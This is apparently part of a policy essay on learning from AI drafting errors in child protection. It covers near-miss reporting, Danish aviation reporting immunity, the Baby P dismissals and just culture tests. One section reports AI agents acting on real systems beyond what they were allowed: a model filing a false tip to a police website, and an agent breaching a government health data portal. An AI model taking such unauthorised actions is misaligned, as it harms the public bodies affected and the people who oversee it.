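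It may also be useful to collect reports from more than one group of people. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of staff. In an emergency department study that Wei and Heim cite, health staff identified the most new incidents, but patients and relatives also helped identify them. In child protection, parents might recognise a false detail that no official could, though they would have little reason to report a draft that made them look too good.

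### Whether near misses and accidents share causes

Collecting near misses prevents harm only if they have something in common with the events that do harm. The usual argument that they do goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers often draw this as a pyramid and conclude that preventing events at the bottom will prevent a proportionate number at the top.

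In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), the safety consultant Fred Manuele objected that nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because his original records are not available. He also argued that employers had reduced minor injuries without an equal fall in serious ones. In *Accidents and fatal accidents* (1998), Saloniemi and Oksanen found that fatal and non-fatal accidents in Finnish construction tended to move in opposite directions. Firms may have reported fewer minor accidents when conditions were worst, or the two kinds of accident may have had different causes. Either way, a falling count of minor accidents would not have shown that work was getting safer.

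Near misses and accidents could still have similar causes even if the ratio is wrong. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) tested this in *Accident versus near miss causation*, using reports from British railways. They compared 21 types of cause across near misses, events that damaged property, and events that injured or killed someone. Only three types differed significantly in how often they appeared. This supports the idea that near misses and accidents on the railways share causes, although the study may have had too few cases to detect other differences.

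The disagreement matters less when investigators compare events of the same kind. A misjudged risk assessment has the same causes whether or not a lawyer later catches it, so learning from a caught one should help prevent others. But a misspelt name and a misjudged risk assessment may have almost nothing in common except the chatbot, so a department could eliminate hundreds of spelling mistakes without making children any safer.

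Near-miss records should group errors by how they could lead to harm. Nobody should use Heinrich's ratio of one major injury in every 330 accidents to predict serious AI errors from the total logged, or to conclude that an office with only 100 logged mistakes is safe.

### When the AI company knows first

In the Victorian case, the public body knew about the error and OpenAI probably did not. The reverse was true in two cases from 2026. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding this and other unintended actions on real websites.

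In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The Philadelphia tip is close to a near miss, since it apparently misled nobody. The Medicare breach is harder to classify because unauthorised access can be a harm in itself, whatever the agent did next. In both cases, a public body could not check its own systems for related damage until a company told it to look. A database that relies on news reports would have had nothing to record for months.

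Both companies had recorded what their models did, but records are useful only if someone examines them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A public body therefore needs an agreed way to receive warnings from AI companies, and the companies need a deadline for giving them. The public body should also be able to report faults to the companies, since its staff may notice some that the companies' monitoring has missed.

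### Sharing near misses between public bodies

An essay published on Apolitical, a website for public servants, proposes that governments record AI near misses in a common format and share the general lessons without identifying anyone. Public bodies would use their existing risk registers and incident reviews instead of creating a separate bureaucracy for AI. They would also keep AI drafts. Axon's Draft One, which drafts police reports from body-camera audio, already lets American police agencies keep the original draft so investigators can compare it with the officer's final version.

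*Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of Carnegie Mellon University slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, goes further and suggests a mandatory repository under federal oversight, which could collect validated, first-hand reports. It also suggests linking incident reports to governments' public registers of AI systems. Such a link would show which offices use the same tool but not how often, so each office would also have to count its AI-drafted documents before anyone could estimate an incident rate.

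A shared entry for the Victorian case might read:

> A worker drafted a court report with a public chatbot. The draft presented an object as evidence of good care, although the same report had described it as evidence of abuse. The worker and a manager both missed the contradiction. About a week after the report was filed, a lawyer questioned it. The suggested check is to compare the list of strengths with the list of concerns before signing.

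This would give another department more information about prevention than the current description of Incident 807 does, and it leaves out the child's age, the toy and the charges. It still might not be anonymous. OVIC points out that people can sometimes identify someone from the details that remain after names are removed. In a small town, the month and the name of the court might be enough. If the people running the system published only patterns that several offices had reported, the first warning of a new danger would arrive late. A better compromise would be to give the details to a small group of analysts and send everyone else the suggested check.

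The time needed to record near misses depends mostly on how much staff have to write. If staff across a government recorded 2,000 near misses a month and spent 15 minutes on each, they would need 500 hours a month, roughly the work of three full-time employees. Specialists would then have to read the reports, and someone would have to act on them. The workload would be smaller if staff filled in a two-minute form for most near misses and wrote a fuller account only of those that meet the test for closer review.

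Ministers would also have to accept that a department that starts asking for reports of near misses will seem to have more of them than one that never asks, and that journalists or opposition politicians may treat it as more dangerous. Publishing the number of reports alongside the changes they led to would help a little. The system would still depend on workers being willing to report errors that nobody else has noticed.

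## What dismissing the worker does to reporting

Suppose a social worker rereads a court report a week after filing it and finds that a chatbot has described a danger to the child as one of the family's strengths. Nobody else has noticed. The worker can either tell a manager, who can ask the court to accept a corrected report, or say nothing and hope the mistake does no damage. If the department dismissed the last person who made such a mistake, the worker has a good reason to keep quiet.

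Supporters of dismissal expect it to prevent many of these mistakes. Staff who have seen a colleague lose a job over an unread draft will be more likely to read their own. Dismissal also stops a careless worker from endangering more of that employer's clients and shows families and other staff that the department takes its rules seriously.

Deterrence works best on people who know they are taking a risk. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide for airlines and air traffic services, includes two opposing legal views on whether punishment can deter people who don't. The American Law Institute argued that the prospect of punishment gives people "an additional motive to take care before acting", even if they would only have created a risk by accident. The scholars Robinson and Grall argued that someone who is unaware of a risk is arguably neither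 blameworthy nor deterrable. Both views can be right about AI drafts. A worker who submits an unread draft knows they haven't read it, so the threat of dismissal may change their mind, but a worker who reads the draft carefully and still misses an error never made a choice that the threat could influence.

Opponents of dismissal worry that colleagues may hide their own mistakes, or hesitate to report a friend's use of a chatbot if the friend could be fired for it. The employer also loses its best witness to the error, as the Victorian department did when its worker resigned. And once the worker has left, managers can treat the problem as solved, even though the workload, the software and the manager's review have not changed.

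An employer can sometimes protect clients without dismissing the worker. It can stop the worker from writing court reports while it investigates, which also keeps the worker available as a witness.

### When a worker would report their own error

In a simple model, a worker who reports an error expects a penalty R. A worker who hides it receives a penalty C if someone later discovers it, which happens with probability q. A worker who cares only about penalties will report the error when R is less than q × C.

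The figures in this example are invented. If a written warning counts as a penalty of 2 and dismissal as 10, and a hidden error has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, a worker who expects a warning for reporting and dismissal if caught hiding faces a penalty of 2 for reporting and an expected penalty of 0.1 × 10, or 1, for hiding. The penalty for hiding looks smaller, so the worker has a reason to hide the error. If the department keeps logs that raise the chance of discovery to three in ten, the expected penalty for hiding rises to 3 and the worker reports the error. The department could get the same result without logs by responding to honest reports with extra training that workers see as a penalty of less than 1.

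If the department dismisses people for the error itself, R rises to 10, the same as C. Hiding the error then carries a lower expected penalty than reporting it, unless discovery is certain. An employer can do little worse to someone than dismiss them, so the department can punish hiding an error more severely than reporting it only by reducing the penalty for workers who report. A professional regulator could restore some of the difference between R and C by taking away the licence of a worker who hid an error.

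The overall effect depends on how many errors dismissal prevents and how many reports it discourages. If staff make 100 errors that they later notice themselves, and report 60 per cent of them, 40 remain hidden. The table shows how this number could change.

| Situation (invented figures) | Errors | Share reported | Hidden errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any dismissals | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| After dismissals | 70 | 20% | 56 |
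| After dismissals, if errors fall by half | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| Logging, and a heavier penalty for concealment than for error | 70 | 60% | 28 |

In the second row, staff make 30 fewer errors, but 16 more stay hidden. At that reporting rate, errors would have to fall by half to keep the number of hidden errors from rising. But if errors fell to 70 and reporting fell only to 50 per cent, 35 errors would stay hidden, and dismissal would have helped. The last row assumes that sanctions can still prevent 30 errors without discouraging reports, which is the result supporters of a just culture hope for.

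Hidden errors matter most because nobody corrects them. The model leaves out the worker's conscience, and many social workers would report a danger to a child whatever the consequences for themselves. It also leaves out errors the worker never notices. Logging is less useful than the table suggests if staff respond by using chatbots on their own phones, or if nobody reads the logs.

### Denmark's protected reports

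Danish air traffic controllers used to say little about losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, because they feared sanctions. In 1997 freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports. The next year it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors.

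A Danish law on reporting aviation safety events took effect in August 2001. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) explains that staff had to report these events, that the authorities could not disclose the reports, and that nobody could use a report to prosecute the person who submitted it. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), staff must report within 72 hours to get immunity. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse, so it mainly protects people who report near misses. Employers can still retrain people who report or limit their duties, but not as a punishment.

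The law changed all three parts of the reporting model. It cut the penalty for reporting to nearly zero and introduced a fine for failing to report. It also made discovery more likely, because pilots and controllers often see the same event and both have to report it. A pilot's report does not incriminate a controller who also reports the event, so a controller who stays silent is relying on the pilot to stay silent too.

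Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year of the new system, compared with 15 the year before. These figures exaggerate the change, because the new system also covered many kinds of event that staff had not previously reported. Reports of losses of separation alone rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. Reports of operational events in flight rose by more than 75 per cent. The authority then received an average of about 3,700 reports a year from across Danish aviation until 2007, so the increase outlasted any early enthusiasm.

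The Danish authority also acted on the reports. Its analysts noticed many cases of aircraft entering, or nearly entering, a runway without permission. They traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout, and the authority ran a safety campaign. Christensen shows 23 such events involving private aircraft in 2002, 52 in 2003 and nine in 2006. Less reporting could explain some of that fall, but the authority could not have focused on one airport without the reports.

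Denmark changed the duty to report, confidentiality and punishment at the same time, so nobody can tell how much immunity alone contributed. The fall after 1997 suggests that confidentiality matters a good deal, and a Dutch case suggests that prosecution matters too. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew at Schiphol airport abandoned a take-off when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors later took three air traffic controllers to court, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The journalist Julian Moxon reported that, according to the air traffic agency Eurocontrol, incident reporting then fell by 50 per cent.

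A child protection department could not copy the Danish rules exactly. The court and the family need to know that a report was wrong, so the error cannot stay confidential. But the department could keep the reporter's account away from the managers who decide on discipline, and promise not to punish an honest mistake that a worker reports promptly.

### Hospital units that recorded more errors

Colleagues and managers also affect whether people report. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied eight units in two American teaching hospitals, expecting the well-led units to make fewer drug errors. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit and its nurse manager.

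The units that rated their nurse managers higher had more recorded errors. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Recorded rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. That ranking also matched the error rates closely, except for one unit.

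Good leadership probably doesn't cause drug errors, so Edmondson suspected that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report them. The strongest support for this is that errors known only from voluntary reports correlated at 0.79 with ratings of the manager's coaching. For errors that investigators also found in the charts, where willingness to report matters less, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

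The study covered only eight units, so one unusual unit could change these results considerably. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors staff made from the errors somebody detected. Her study is good evidence that a high error count can come from openness, but it can't show that open units were safer.

A nurse in one of the stricter units told Edmondson that she had been made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001). Edmondson found that wards of the same hospital differed in this way, depending on particular doctors and nurse managers. A department-wide promise not to punish honest mistakes may therefore mean little to a worker whose own manager humiliates people.

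The lesson may apply even more to child protection. A wrong dose often leaves evidence in a chart, but a misjudged sentence in a family assessment may not, so managers would depend more on workers to report the error.

### The dismissals in Haringey

Peter Connelly was 17 months old when he died in August 2007. Haringey, the London council responsible for protecting him, already had a child protection plan for him because of concerns about neglect and abuse. The council gave his social worker, Maria Ward, and her manager, Gillie Christou, a written warning under a simplified disciplinary procedure for fairly minor breaches, according to Kingsley Napley's *Case Update* (2013).

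In November 2008 Baby P's mother, her boyfriend and the boyfriend's brother were convicted of causing or allowing his death. The case caused a public outcry, much of it directed at Haringey. The council's new director of children's services commissioned a report on the earlier discipline of the two social workers. The report called that discipline "blatantly unsafe, unsound and inadequate", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal rejects unfair dismissal claim by Baby P social workers*. Haringey began fresh proceedings and dismissed both women for gross misconduct in April 2009, according to Community Care's *Baby P social workers lose appeal against sacking*. They challenged the dismissals at an employment tribunal and in two appeals, and lost each time.

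Those rulings concerned whether the council had acted reasonably as an employer, not whether dismissal made other children safer. The social work regulator thought it unfair to judge the two women without considering Haringey's staff shortages, caseloads and poor supervision. Ward was responsible for 18 or 19 children, although the recommended maximum was 13, according to The Guardian's *Baby P social workers promise to fight on after sacking appeal* (2012).

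Sharon Shoesmith, the council's director of children's services when Peter died, had more success in court. After the trial, ministers ordered an urgent inspection, which took less than three weeks instead of the usual five months. The inspectors criticised social care, health and police services, and named no individuals in their report. On the day they submitted it, the education secretary, Ed Balls, removed Shoesmith from her post. Haringey dismissed her later that month, without notice or compensation.

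In *Shoesmith v Ofsted & Others* (2011), the Court of Appeal ruled that Balls and the council had both acted unlawfully because neither had treated Shoesmith fairly. Lord Justice Maurice Kay wrote that accountability "is not synonymous with 'Heads must roll'". He reasoned that an accountable person has to explain what went wrong and therefore needs a proper chance to do so. He added that she should not have been "summarily scapegoated". The court did not decide whether she was to blame.

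Kay was concerned with fairness to Shoesmith, but his reasoning also applies to learning from failures. An employer that dismisses someone before hearing their explanation may never find out why the failure happened, whether that person is a director or a social worker who signed a chatbot's draft.

There is little direct evidence of how the dismissals affected reporting. *'Baby P' social workers lose appeal*, from the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), describes a survey of more than 1,000 social workers, half of whom said they were afraid to speak out because of possible repercussions. Without an earlier survey for comparison, nobody can tell whether the dismissals caused that fear. BASW also said that Haringey's social workers knew about poor conditions when Peter died but had not raised the alarm as the public would have hoped. That silence came before the dismissals, so it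 must have had other causes.

### The rise in care applications

A social worker who expects blame for leaving a child at home may ask a court to remove the child, even if more support for the family would be better. People often cite court figures as evidence that this fear changed social work after Peter's death. In December 2008 councils made 693 applications for care orders, 66 per cent more than in December 2007, according to Family Law's *Care applications increase by 66%* (2009). The figures came from Cafcass, the agency that represents children's interests in family courts.

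The size of the rise in care applications depends heavily on the starting point. The Independent's *Sharp rise in care applications after death of Baby P* reported that monthly applications had fallen to 367 in June 2008 and reached 739 in March 2009. Measured from that low, they doubled in nine months. Masson's *Caring about care proceedings* quotes two headlines that the same newspaper ran three days apart in November 2008, one about a sharp fall in the numbers taken into care and the other about a sharp rise in applications.

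Other changes may explain part of the low number of applications. In May 2008 the court fee for a fully contested case rose from £150 to £5,225, according to New Law Journal's *The cost of child protection* (2008). New rules on preparing cases may also have delayed some applications. But applications in December 2008 were still two thirds higher than in December 2007, before the fee increase. A return to normal can't explain that rise, although a backlog of delayed cases might explain some of it.

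The additional applications may have been justified. When Cafcass asked the guardians who represent children in court about a sample of cases, they considered 98 per cent of the applications well timed or overdue, according to Community Care's *Most post-Baby P care cases 'appropriately timed', survey finds*. The same publicity could have influenced the guardians, but their answers suggest that many social workers had previously waited too long. Full Fact's *Is the case of Baby P still driving a rise in applications* noted that guardians in a later survey mentioned councils' own practices more often than Peter's case.

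The rise also lasted for years. By 2013 care applications were up by 70 per cent, but they had fallen in 13 of 152 councils, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Care applications up 70% since Baby P but major variations among councils*. Fear of blame alone would not explain such variation. Rick Hood, a social work lecturer, suggested that abuse might have increased, other agencies and the public might have become more vigilant, or people might have begun acting on less serious concerns. Masson, Parton and Pösö (2021), in *England*, describe substantial cuts to preventive services after 2010, which could have left more families to reach a crisis.

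The best reason not to attribute the rise to the dismissals is that applications had already jumped to 592 in November 2008, before Balls removed Shoesmith and five months before Haringey dismissed Ward and Christou. The figures are fair evidence that publicity and blame made councils more cautious, but they don't show whether social workers reported their own errors.

### Ten replies from nearly 900 staff

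The closest thing to evidence about staff who use AI comes from the Victorian department, which emailed nearly 900 people who had visited ChatGPT's website and got ten replies. The low response shows that such a request yields little information about how staff use these tools, but it doesn't show that the others were hiding something.

Many recipients may ignore emails from the technology department, and the request for safe uses gave nobody a reason to mention a mistake. OVIC does not report how many replies such emails normally get, or whether the recipients knew that a colleague had resigned over ChatGPT.

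The department could have tested for fear by sending a random half of the staff the same request with a link to an anonymous form. If many more people had answered anonymously, that would have been good evidence that they were worried about being identified. If hardly anyone had answered either version, lack of interest would have been the more likely explanation.

Colleagues had known for months that the worker used ChatGPT, but there is no record that any of them raised it before the lawyer did. They may have wanted to protect the worker, or they may have thought there was nothing to report because the department had no rule on such tools.

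### The moral crumple zone

Dismissal can also put the blame on someone who had little control over what went wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve that should have closed stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading operators used instead was misleading. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. She accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the plant's designers had given them bad information and its managers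 had neglected maintenance.

The Victorian worker only partly fits this description. They chose to use ChatGPT, and both statements about the doll were in the draft in front of them, so they had far more control than the operators. But they did not choose the department's lack of rules and training, or the manager's weak review.

The term "moral crumple zone" fits better when a social worker signs an inaccurate note from a transcription tool that kept no audio, or when a manager has 20 minutes to verify a long report. A policy that requires a human to approve every AI draft can create a moral crumple zone if it makes that person responsible without giving them the time or records to check the draft.

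### Just culture tests

A just culture protects honest mistakes and the people who report them, but sanctions recklessness and concealment. To tell these apart, the Global Aviation Information Network recommends a series of questions that James Reason, the psychologist behind the Swiss cheese model, published in 1997. An investigator applies them separately to each unsafe act:

1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it may be sabotage and a matter for the police.
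2. Were alcohol or drugs involved? If so, the person may be culpable, unless there was a medical reason.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety rule? If so, was the rule available, clear, correct and possible to follow? Breaking a good rule may be reckless, but if the rule was unworkable, the organisation shares the fault.
4. Would a well-motivated and equally competent peer have done the same in that situation? If so, the person is probably blameless. If not, the investigator checks for poor training, selection or lack of experience before considering negligence.
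5. Has the person made similar errors before? If so, they may need training or a different task, but are not necessarily to blame.

None of these questions is about the harm done, so a near miss gets the same answers as an identical error that hurt someone. Reason wrote that only about 10 per cent of the unsafe acts behind bad events seemed culpable in the aviation organisations that had tried this approach. If that is roughly true of social work, a department could promise protection to most people who report a mistake.

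The questions give different results for different kinds of AI error. Suppose a worker with no training or rules on AI uses a chatbot in good faith, checks the draft, and misses a subtle misjudgement. If most competent colleagues would have missed it too, the worker is blameless and the department should provide training. The Victorian contradiction about the doll was not subtle, and a competent peer who read the report carefully would probably have spotted it. Lack of AI training doesn't explain leaving it in a court report, so negligence is possible. The manager missed it too, which is some evidence that others would have, but the manager may also have been careless.

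In another case, a worker knows that the department has banned chatbots but uses one on a private phone. The investigator would ask whether the ban was clear and whether staff could realistically do their work without breaking it. If so, the worker may have been reckless, and dismissal could be justified even if a lawyer caught every mistake. If the whole team did the same and the manager knew, the fault extends beyond the worker. Patrick Hudson, another psychologist, expanded Reason's questions to cover this situation. He calls such behaviour a routine violation and holds everyone who tolerated it responsible, including supervisors and managers.

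A heavy sanction is easiest to justify when a worker finds a dangerous error in a filed report, tells nobody and deletes the chatbot conversation. The original error may have been blameless, but concealing it is a separate, deliberate act. Concealment is also worse for the child, because the court may rely on the report before anyone corrects it.

Asking whether competent peers would have done the same can wrongly excuse concealment, because in a department that dismisses people for honest mistakes, many of them might also hide an error. The policy should therefore state that hiding a known danger is misconduct, whatever others would have done. This rule will be fair only if the department has first made honest reporting safe. Workers also need to know that someone who never noticed an error, or who needed an hour to check it before telling a manager, has not concealed anything.

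### Whether managers would apply the tests fairly

Critics object that managers can reach whatever result they want, because managers decide who counts as a competent peer, whether a rule was workable and whether a worker knew about it. A manager who signed the faulty report has an interest in blaming its author, and outcome bias makes a mistake look worse after a child has been hurt.

The Haringey case shows how much such judgements can vary. The council first decided that the women's conduct merited a written warning, and later that it was gross misconduct. The first inquiry may have been too lenient, as the report commissioned by the council suggested, or the outcry may have made the second harsher. Either way, staff who watched could hardly have predicted what would happen to them if they admitted a mistake.

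Without the tests, managers would still have this discretion and would have to give fewer reasons for whom they discipline. It would be better to take the decision away from the worker's own managers. The Global Aviation Information Network suggests a team drawn from safety, operations, management and human resources, and wants the people who collect reports to be separate from those who can impose sanctions. For an AI error, a department could add social workers from another office to answer the question about peers. The team could decide before learning whether anyone was harmed, and the worker should be able to respond and appeal. The team should also apply the same questions to the manager who approved the draft and the leaders who wrote the rules.

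A department can check whether its panels are consistent by giving several of them the same invented cases and varying details such as the worker's seniority. If the panels reach different decisions about the same conduct, staff have good reason not to trust the promise of protection, and the department should correct the process before asking anyone to rely on it.
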